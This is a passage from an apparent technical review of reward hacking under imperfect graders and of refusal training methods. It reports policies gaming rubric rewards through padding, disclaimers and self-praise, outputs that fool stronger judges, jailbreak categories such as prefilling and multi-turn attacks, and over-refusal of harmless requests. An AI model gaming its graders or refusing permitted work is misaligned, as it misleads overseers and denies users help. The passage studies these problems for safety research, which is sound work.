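A better grader cannot make up for a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the model it started from. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

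| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The probable cause is that the rubrics mainly rewarded responses for what they included. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors and other unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

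A single criterion within a direct target can act as a surrogate, as with safety disclaimers. Before training, the policy met 25.6% of the criteria that required a disclaimer. After training it met 60.4%, but its safety rating had fallen slightly. A sentence advising the user to consult a doctor satisfies such a criterion whether or not the rest of the answer is safe.

The judges' preference for the untrained model may partly reflect their instructions, which favoured short answers. They had to rate conciseness and score a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of mistakes, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. This seems to be roughly what happened, since the number of incorrect claims tended to rise as the policy met more "contain this" criteria on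 a given prompt, but the error rate did not. On HealthBench prompts, where responses grew by a factor of only 1.7, the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. No human readers compared the two models' answers, so it is unclear how far patients or doctors would share the judges' preference.

Improving the grader still helped. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each configuration had only one training run, so these figures don't show how much results vary between runs.

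Developers can also vary which rubric criteria count during training. Yang and colleagues removed a random subset of the criteria from the reward at every training step, so that no criterion always counted. They used the same subset for all responses to a prompt to keep the scores comparable. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late-training score from the stronger judge by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when no criteria were removed. Random removal also cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks.

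*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. How developers write the rubric also matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect graders, reports that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubrics drew on such answers.

### How accepted errors spread

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse the simplest imperfect grader, which gives only a pass or a fail. They assume that it passes every correct response but also some incorrect ones. Responses then fall into three groups: correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses.

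Let $p$ be the probability that the grader accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are errors. The probability that a response is both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. Suppose that during training $p$ rises from 50% to 80% and $q$ rises from 10% to 50%. The probability of an accepted, correct response then falls from 45% to 40%. If $q$ had stayed at 10%, it would have risen to 72%. The reward depends only on $p$, so it rises by 30 percentage points in both cases.

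To find out when the share of errors grows, Moya and colleagues follow the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses. Write $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ for the probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of their logarithms, which are the directions in which to change the model's weights to raise each probability fastest. If training follows the gradient of the acceptance rate exactly, then

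$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The share of errors grows whenever the bracket is positive. The part containing $q$ is never negative. It arises because accepted errors affect the weights in proportion to how common they already are, so errors can reinforce themselves.

The other part measures whether learning to be correct also makes the errors more likely, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and padded wrong answers are longer still. A policy that learns to write longer answers will produce more correct ones, but padded wrong answers will increase even faster. If learning to be correct instead makes the errors less likely, this part is negative and can outweigh the first part.

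For a policy that chooses among just three responses, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable score for each, the rate simplifies to $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. The more common accepted response therefore gains on the other. If the policy starts with 30% correct responses and 20% accepted errors, the errors' share of accepted responses shrinks. If the two figures are swapped, that share grows. Whether a flaw in the grader is harmless or ruinous can thus depend on the policy being trained.

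When responses share weights, as they do in a neural network, errors can also become dominant even if they start as a minority. In small simulations, Moya and colleagues started policies with different proportions of errors among the accepted responses. At 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

### Which flaws a policy exploits

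In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the reward to see which ones a policy finds, and when. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers recorded the rubric score separately from the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

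For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs, the model produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

Self-praise was the slowest flaw to take hold, at steps 460 and 478, but it did the most damage. On a benchmark for following instructions, the starting model scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Because such a damaging flaw can take hold this late, a short trial run that looks clean is weak evidence that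 a grader is safe to use.

How soon policies exploited a feature seemed to depend on how it related to good work. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. For the features that policies exploited sooner, the odds were roughly equal in both groups. Ordinary training may therefore have discouraged self-praise at first, although six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

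In another experiment with planted patterns, reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind of bad response by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted which pattern came first in only six. For example, a flaw that the policy produces once in 100 responses and the grader accepts 30% of the time will at first earn more rewards than one that the policy produces once in 1,000 responses and the grader accepts 90% of the time. Developers therefore need to test a grader on responses from the policy they plan to train.

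The damage also depends on the type of error. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure this in their access-control experiment because the program has only 124,416 possible inputs, few enough to score any explanation exactly. They degraded the grader in seven ways, trained a policy with each version for 150 steps, and recorded the exact score during training.

Before training, they estimated each grader's selection error, the probability that it picks the worse of two explanations. The starting policy's true faithfulness was 0.731. Where the table gives two final figures, each comes from a separate run.

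| Flaw in the grader | Selection error | True faithfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact score) | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Merges similar features | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the program's rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
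| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The grader that did not penalize irrelevant features led to the reward hacking described earlier, with one explanation citing eight features where three mattered. With the grader that checked only the decision, nearly every response stated the decision correctly and got full marks, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreadings gave the policy nothing to exploit, but they obscured the training signal, and at a rate of 30% they did as much harm as the reward hacking.

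The grader that lacked a rule gave scores far below the true ones but still worked well, because it mostly ranked responses to the same prompt correctly. A language model judge also ranked most pairs correctly, and the policy trained with it reached 0.865.

For the same amount of misranking, graders that overrated responses did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise checking a grader's rankings before training and preferring one that errs on the strict side. In their replications with other software and models, failing to penalize irrelevant features lowered true faithfulness in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

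### What an audit adds

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone is not enough for developers who can't compute the true score to detect wrong responses that the grader accepted. The record contains the prompts, responses, scores and weight updates. The proof compares two situations with the same prompts, starting policy and grader. In one, every response that the grader accepts is correct, and in the other, some of them are wrong. Training uses only the grader's scores, so with the same random choices both situations produce the same record. An alarm that depends only on the record must therefore go off in both or in neither.

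For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. This includes penalties on how much the policy changes, although these can help in practice, as they did with learned rewards.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every task, but a monitor can still succeed if it uses outside knowledge of what a good response looks like. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compared responses from different stages of training without access to the separate bonus scores. It detected the exploitation in all six of their hacked runs, and the best version placed the start of the exploitation within 20 steps of the reference point on average.

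Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a second grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. However, it measures progress on the rubric and can't be used to detect what the rubric omits.

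The same test showed that the starting model could already give much better answers. The panel scored it at 0.75 on medical questions when the rubric was in its prompt. Training with the weak grader never raised its score above 0.38 when it answered without the rubric.

An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use errors found in audits to estimate which change in the weights would make accepted errors more likely, then move the weights in the opposite direction. Before moving them, they remove the part of this correction that would change the acceptance rate. Acceptance then initially grows as fast as it would have without the correction, so any reduction in accepted errors becomes an equal gain in correct responses. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the reward's tendency to increase errors.

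They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The grader checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right pair but had mistakes earlier, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they taught the model both to solve the task and to copy the hint.

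Ordinary GRPO raised acceptance on test prompts from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing a random quarter of accepted responses, about 72 in all, still gave 95.2%. A simpler version that did not protect the acceptance rate did equally well in the end but improved more slowly.

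This result is encouraging, but the task was very small, and a program could audit each answer without error. Audits of medical advice or refusals would be slower and less certain. They would also have to judge the response against the stated goal, because an auditor who relies on the training rubric will miss whatever the rubric omits. A more capable model used as the auditor can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that were trained with reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to evaluate them, reaching a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

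## Refusal: raising the probability of refusing versus widening a preference margin

Many developers teach refusal without a grader. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and apply SFT to the refusals or DPO to the pairs. Both losses are surrogates, but SFT's is closer to the goal because it raises the probability of refusing. DPO widens the preference margin between the refusal and the harmful answer, and a model with a wide margin can still comply with most harmful requests.

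### How DPO's push towards refusing fades

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace this weakness to DPO's gradient. Let $y_s$ be the safe response to a harmful prompt $x$, $y_h$ the harmful response, and $m$ the margin: the safe response's change in log-probability from the reference model, minus the harmful one's. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and each training step moves the model's weights in the direction

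$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta m}}\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y_s|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_h|x)\Big]$$

The term in brackets raises the probability of the safe response and lowers that of the harmful one. The fraction in front scales the update and depends only on the margin. Once the margin is large enough, the update shrinks to nearly zero, even if the safe response is still unlikely.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain refusal 20% of the time, the paired harmful answer 20% of the time, and other responses, many of them also harmful, the remaining 60%. After some training, these probabilities are 15%, 0.001% and 85%. The margin is now 9.6. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.008, and the factor scaling its gradient is about 60 times smaller than at the start. The loss is close to zero even though the model has become less likely to give the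 refusal.

SFT would still train the model strongly toward refusing here, because its gradient, $\nabla\log\pi(y_s|x)$, has a constant weight of 1 and shrinks only as the refusal's probability approaches 100%.

DPO also puts no direct pressure on responses outside the pair. Raising one response's log-probability normally lowers the raw scores, or logits, of all the others, and lowering it raises them. DPO trains on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so these effects cancel for responses outside the pair. Training can still shift those responses indirectly because all responses share the same weights, and the loss doesn't penalize harmful ones for becoming more likely.

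### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked at which responses gain probability when the preferred one loses it. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

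Their analysis traces this result to the vectors a model stores for each word. DPO raises the probability of other words according to how well their vectors line up with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Subtracting two similar vectors can remove much of the meaning they share, so the words that become more likely may be unrelated to the preferred word or even opposite in meaning.

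Safety training with DPO can make a model refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. Both models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one. Although the training aimed only to make the models refuse, it reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

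Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. But keeping the original DPO loss and training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar in the model's internal representations raised refusal rates more. DPO also worked as intended on a set of human-labelled responses from many different models. The fading gradient is therefore a weakness of the loss, but how much harm it does depends heavily on the training pairs.

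A developer can't detect the failure from the training metrics. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes DPO runs on a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. In one run, the preference margin and accuracy were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts when it generated its own responses. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply.

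### Separate terms for refusing and for harmful text

Zhao and colleagues replace the margin with two separate terms. Their loss, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), is

$$-\log\pi(y_s \mid x,\, y_h^{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_h|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h|x)}\right)$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal, but the context includes both the harmful request and $y_h^{<k}$, the opening of the harmful response cut off at a random point. This trains the model to break off a compliant answer and refuse. Ordinary refusal data does not include this situation, so a model trained on it may continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

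The second term is negative preference optimization, a method from unlearning that makes the harmful response less likely than it was under the reference model. Its gradient starts with a weight of 1, which shrinks as that response becomes rare. In the numerical example, the weight would have fallen to about 0.014, while the gradient towards refusing would still have a weight of 1. Suppressing one harmful answer therefore no longer stops the training to refuse.

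A variant called W-DOOR gives some tokens of the refusal more weight than others. A long refusal contains a few decisive words, such as "cannot", and many that hardly matter. To find the decisive ones, Zhao and colleagues use a model trained with DPO. The weight of a token is

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where both probabilities are for that token given the text before it. With $\tau = 5$, as in their main results, a token that DPO has made 32 times more likely gets a weight of 2, and one that DPO has made half as likely gets 0.87. DPO is a poor way to make whole refusals likely, but the changes it makes to individual tokens still contain useful information about which words turn a response into a refusal.

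### Results on Llama and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which already had some safety training. They used 400 harmful prompts and 400 ordinary instructions. They generated the refusals with the original model and the harmful responses with a copy fine-tuned to comply. An SFT loss on the ordinary instructions helped preserve general ability.

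The evaluation covers four categories of attack. Multi-turn attacks approach the harmful request gradually over a conversation. Prefilling attacks supply the opening of a compliant answer. The other two use automated search to find text that makes the model comply, one producing arbitrary strings and the other readable text. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that look dangerous, and HellaSwag tests common sense. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in every column except the last.

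| Model and training | Multi-turn | Prefilling | Arbitrary string | Readable text | XSTest refusals | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 52.1 | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 40.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama, RR | 21.3 | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama, TAR | 51.1 | 53.6 | 35.9 | 57.8 | 30.2 | 52.2 |
| Llama, SFT | 51.1 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama, DPO | 52.1 | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 45.6 | 56.4 |
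| Llama, DOOR | 48.9 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama, W-DOOR | 44.7 | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.0 | 57.3 |
| Gemma, original | 55.4 | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 42.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemma, SFT | 50.5 | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemma, DPO | 44.6 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma, DOOR | 52.5 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 40.7 | 50.4 |
| Gemma, W-DOOR | 34.7 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 44.0 | 50.7 |

Representation rerouting (RR) alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output. It did better than W-DOOR in every category except prefilling. However, the comparison is not matched, because RR's developers had trained the model on attacks in the style of one of the tests and had included XSTest in the data for preserving ordinary behaviour. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) aims to stop people from removing safety training by fine-tuning, and none of these tests measures resistance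 to such fine-tuning.

The XSTest figures are hard to interpret as rates of over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues report using 350 safe queries, but XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The differences between methods are more informative. W-DOOR refused about 3 percentage points more often than DOOR on both models, and they suspect that W-DOOR's emphasis on switching to a refusal partly explains this.

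The researchers also optimized the attack strings and readable texts only against the original model, then reused them on all the trained models. An attacker who could run the search on W-DOOR itself might succeed more often.

### Objective or data?

The SFT rows already include the harmful openings, so comparing SFT with DOOR isolates the effect of penalizing harmful text. The penalty cut the success rate of arbitrary-string attacks by 5 percentage points on both models but made little difference to prefilling attacks. On multi-turn attacks, DOOR beat SFT by two conversations out of 94 on Llama and did slightly worse than SFT on Gemma.

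SFT resisted prefilling attacks better than DPO. The attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time against SFT and 21.0% against DPO on Llama, and 1.0% and 6.0% on Gemma. On the other attacks, the two methods were close or neither was consistently better. Most of SFT's advantage was therefore on the attack that the added openings in the training data imitate.

The data can't account for all of it, though, because the objective also affected how much the model learned from the same examples. Zhao and colleagues trained models with and without the harmful openings. The openings helped every method they compared, but helped DPO less than SFT. After a harmful opening, the DPO model assigned even less probability to the words of a refusal than the original model did, as the gradient analysis predicts.

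W-DOOR's results were less favourable in an outside test. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained models with W-DOOR and several other methods on a larger public dataset. On Llama3-8B, DPO with safety labels gave fewer harmful responses than W-DOOR on four of seven safety tests. The widest gap was on SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, where the harmful response rates were 14.8% for DPO and 30.5% for W-DOOR. On Qwen2.5-7B, W-DOOR gave fewer harmful responses than DPO on five of the seven tests, including SORRY-Bench (15.0% against 40.9%). But it reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.7% to 57.9% and on a harder mathematics test from 74.8% to 37.2%, while DPO left both almost unchanged.

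Widening a preference margin can also work better than SFT alone. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained by SFT to refuse in Hausa also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding a DPO stage after SFT reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO resisted two jailbreaks better than methods that steer a model's activations, given the same supervision. But the attack success rate against DPO rose by an average of 27 percentage points after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

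### Putting a safety constraint into the pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO's loss and changes the pairs. It starts from a stricter goal than most preference training: maximize helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while never giving an unsafe response. This is equivalent to giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy divides all the probability among safe responses. If the reference policy gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, a refusal 30% and a safe alternative 10%, and the two safe responses are equally helpful, the best policy refuses 75% of the time and offers the alternative 25%.

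Under this reward, a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues therefore relabel pairs that were labelled for helpfulness. They leave a pair alone if the preferred response is safe, swap the two responses if only the rejected one is safe, and discard the pair if both are unsafe. They prove that DPO on the relabelled pairs has the same loss as DPO on preferences drawn from the constrained reward, so training needs only one stage and no reward model.

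They also add an offset $\Delta$ for pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, which changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$. The offset makes DPO's push fade later. With their settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, the push stays near full strength until the margin $m$ approaches 100. The best policy gives no unsafe responses, but training on a finite set of pairs may not find it.

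On held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions with safety labels, a separately trained cost model judged the following shares of responses harmless:

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 38.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 50.5% |
| DPO on safety preferences | 76.8% |
| DPO on safety preferences, with the offset | 93.9% |
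| SafeDPO | 97.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the data. Without the offset, SafeDPO is ordinary DPO on relabelled pairs. Kim and colleagues report that this version was already about as harmless as SafeRLHF, a reinforcement learning method with separate reward and cost models. They describe the offset's effect on other DPO variants as modest, but it added 17 percentage points when they trained on safety preferences.

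On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful responses, while DPO trained on safety preferences responded harmfully to 18.5% of the unsafe prompts. SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF questions, human raters judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 43% and 86.8% for the SFT model it started from. However, the raters were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness.

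### What different training leaves inside the model

Two models that refuse equally often may do so through different internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models in three ways: with SFT, with SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO adds a preference loss to the SFT loss (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, 2025), so, like DOOR, it acts on the probabilities of both the good and the bad response.

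In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of jailbreak prompts and the second is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, both in percent.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO beat plain SFT on both measures in all three models, which supports combining the two kinds of pressure. But ORPO needs preference pairs, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, and some of the gain may come from the different mix of prompts. ORPO also did worse on general ability. On a 200-question knowledge test, the Llama model scored 28.5% after ORPO and 35.5% after SFT.

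Nguyen and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, SFT and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. The team then swapped the activations of single components between harmful and harmless prompts to see which ones affected refusal. In Llama after SFT, the strongest effect came from an attention head that worked against refusal. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. After SFT with reasoning, the strongest effect came from a late feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, and it promoted refusal. After ORPO, the influence was spread over several such layers.

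Plain SFT also left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks that reframe the request. Nguyen and colleagues link this to the reliance on attention heads, but the evidence is a correlation across a few models. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated after all three kinds of training.

They conclude that the training method, and not only the data, shapes how a model refuses. Yet the most distinctive mechanism came from SFT with reasoning, which applies the same loss as plain SFT to different text. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) gives a possible reason the text matters so much. In a 1-billion-parameter model, training on refusals that all opened with the same words concentrated the updates in a few internal directions. An attacker with access to the weights could then disable refusal by removing one of those directions. Varying the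 openings made this attack less effective without changing the loss.

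## Refusal: rewarding a safe answer instead of rewarding a refusal

SFT and DPO differ in how well they raise the probability of refusing, but refusing is itself a surrogate for what developers want, which is for the model to give no meaningful help to wrongdoing. A refusal meets that goal, but so does a warning, a general explanation or a pointer to a safer way of doing the same thing. A refusal also doesn't help people who ask for a harmless reason.

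Refusal training also makes the model's behaviour depend on how a request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to refuse harmful requests. They asked it which battery, current and wiring would set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full, with figures, when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one line when they reworded it to sound slightly more suspicious. Both versions asked for the same information, so a full answer to either would be equally useful to a bomb-maker.

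### A safety reward with nothing to balance it

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested training that rewards safety alone while developing TARS, a method that teaches a model to reason about a request before answering. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model light SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers, then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each prompt. A moderation classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm, such as violence and harassment. The reward was 1 if every rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating.

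This reward scores the harm in the answer, with no reference to refusal, so it targets harmlessness directly. But when all the training prompts were harmful, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model resorted to refusing. When asked "How do I shoot a goal in football?", it reasoned that the user might want to injure another player and declined to explain. In an extreme case, where some of the SFT examples contained no reasoning, the model stopped reasoning and replied only that it couldn't assist.

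The classifier was right to give refusals of harmful prompts the highest score for harmlessness, but a blank or irrelevant reply would deserve the same score. Because training included no harmless prompts, the policy was never penalized for refusing. This kind of over-refusal is a form of overoptimization, in which measured safety stays at its maximum while the model becomes useless for ordinary requests.

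Kim and colleagues fixed this by adding harmless prompts and scoring the model's answers to them with a general preference reward model. Half of the harmless prompts were ambiguous and sounded dangerous. They kept the total at 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. A larger harmful share made the model more resistant to attacks, but it also refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest and reasoned less. Including the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

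With the same prompts and similar amounts of compute, TARS had a better trade-off than SFT and DPO between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. Changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on SFT and DPO. In one test, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote a harmful request to try to get it through. Nearly all responses had properly formatted reasoning, and among those, TARS resisted 94.5% of the attacks and SFT 73.0%. Scoring the model's own responses therefore helped, once the score covered helpfulness as well as safety.

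The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, also warns that a reward based only on a classifier's verdict can make a model degenerate. It therefore proposes a hybrid reward that counts helpfulness as well as safety and discourages refusals.

Kim and Kumar (2026), two of the TARS researchers, say in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning before answering only partly reduces over-refusal. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The models' reasoning rarely covered how to comply, and when it did, the final answer tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that the reasoning often only confirms a decision the model has already made. They instead reward the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and for then giving a safe answer.

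Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole response made the reasoning far more harmful than it needed to be and worsened answers to harmless prompts. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response produced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a better trade-off than TARS at the same size. The reasoning can still contain dangerous details, so developers would have to keep it from users.

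### Which harmless requests a model learns to refuse

Mixing in harmless prompts doesn't always work. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it depends on which prompts developers choose. A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless wording. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video might include "can you help me" and "create a video". If training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model may also learn to refuse those harmless phrases, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

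To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. An uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and 100% after SFT on refusals alone. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. The model refused looser paraphrases less often, down to 45.4% for the loosest version.

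The usual remedy is to add ordinary instructions from a general dataset such as Alpaca. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 examples built from the refusal triggers. They trained on each set with SFT and with reinforcement learning, which used a rule to check whether the response was harmful. The first three columns show the percentage of harmless requests the model refused, and the last two show the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse. Lower is better in every column. OR-Bench Hard consists of harmless prompts that even strong models tend to refuse.

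| Training of the Llama model | School maths | Harmless JailbreakBench | OR-Bench Hard | SORRY-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 16.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| SFT, Alpaca | 95.8 | 96 | 99.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| SFT, trigger-based | 1.0 | 56 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 0 | 67 | 98.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, trigger-based | 0 | 18 | 57.1 | 25.3 | 9.7 |

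After SFT with Alpaca, the model refused nearly all school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning did not cause refusals on mathematics problems, but it still made the model refuse almost everything in OR-Bench Hard. So scoring the model's own responses limited unnecessary refusals to requests that resemble harmful ones, but did not prevent them.

The trigger-based examples helped in both cases, but with reinforcement learning they also raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests the model complied with from 8.2% to 25.3%. Examples further from the original triggers had the opposite effect. After SFT with the loosest paraphrases, the model complied with fewer harmful requests but refused 60.3% of ordinary chat prompts, up from 21.1%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a different balance between refusing ordinary prompts and complying with harmful ones.

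Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Under that test, a harmless general answer to a harmful request counts as a successful attack. The measure has the same flaw as the training, since both count refusal as the only safe response.

### Three kinds of response and two graders

OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within a written safety policy, instead of rewarding a refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe two stages in this training.

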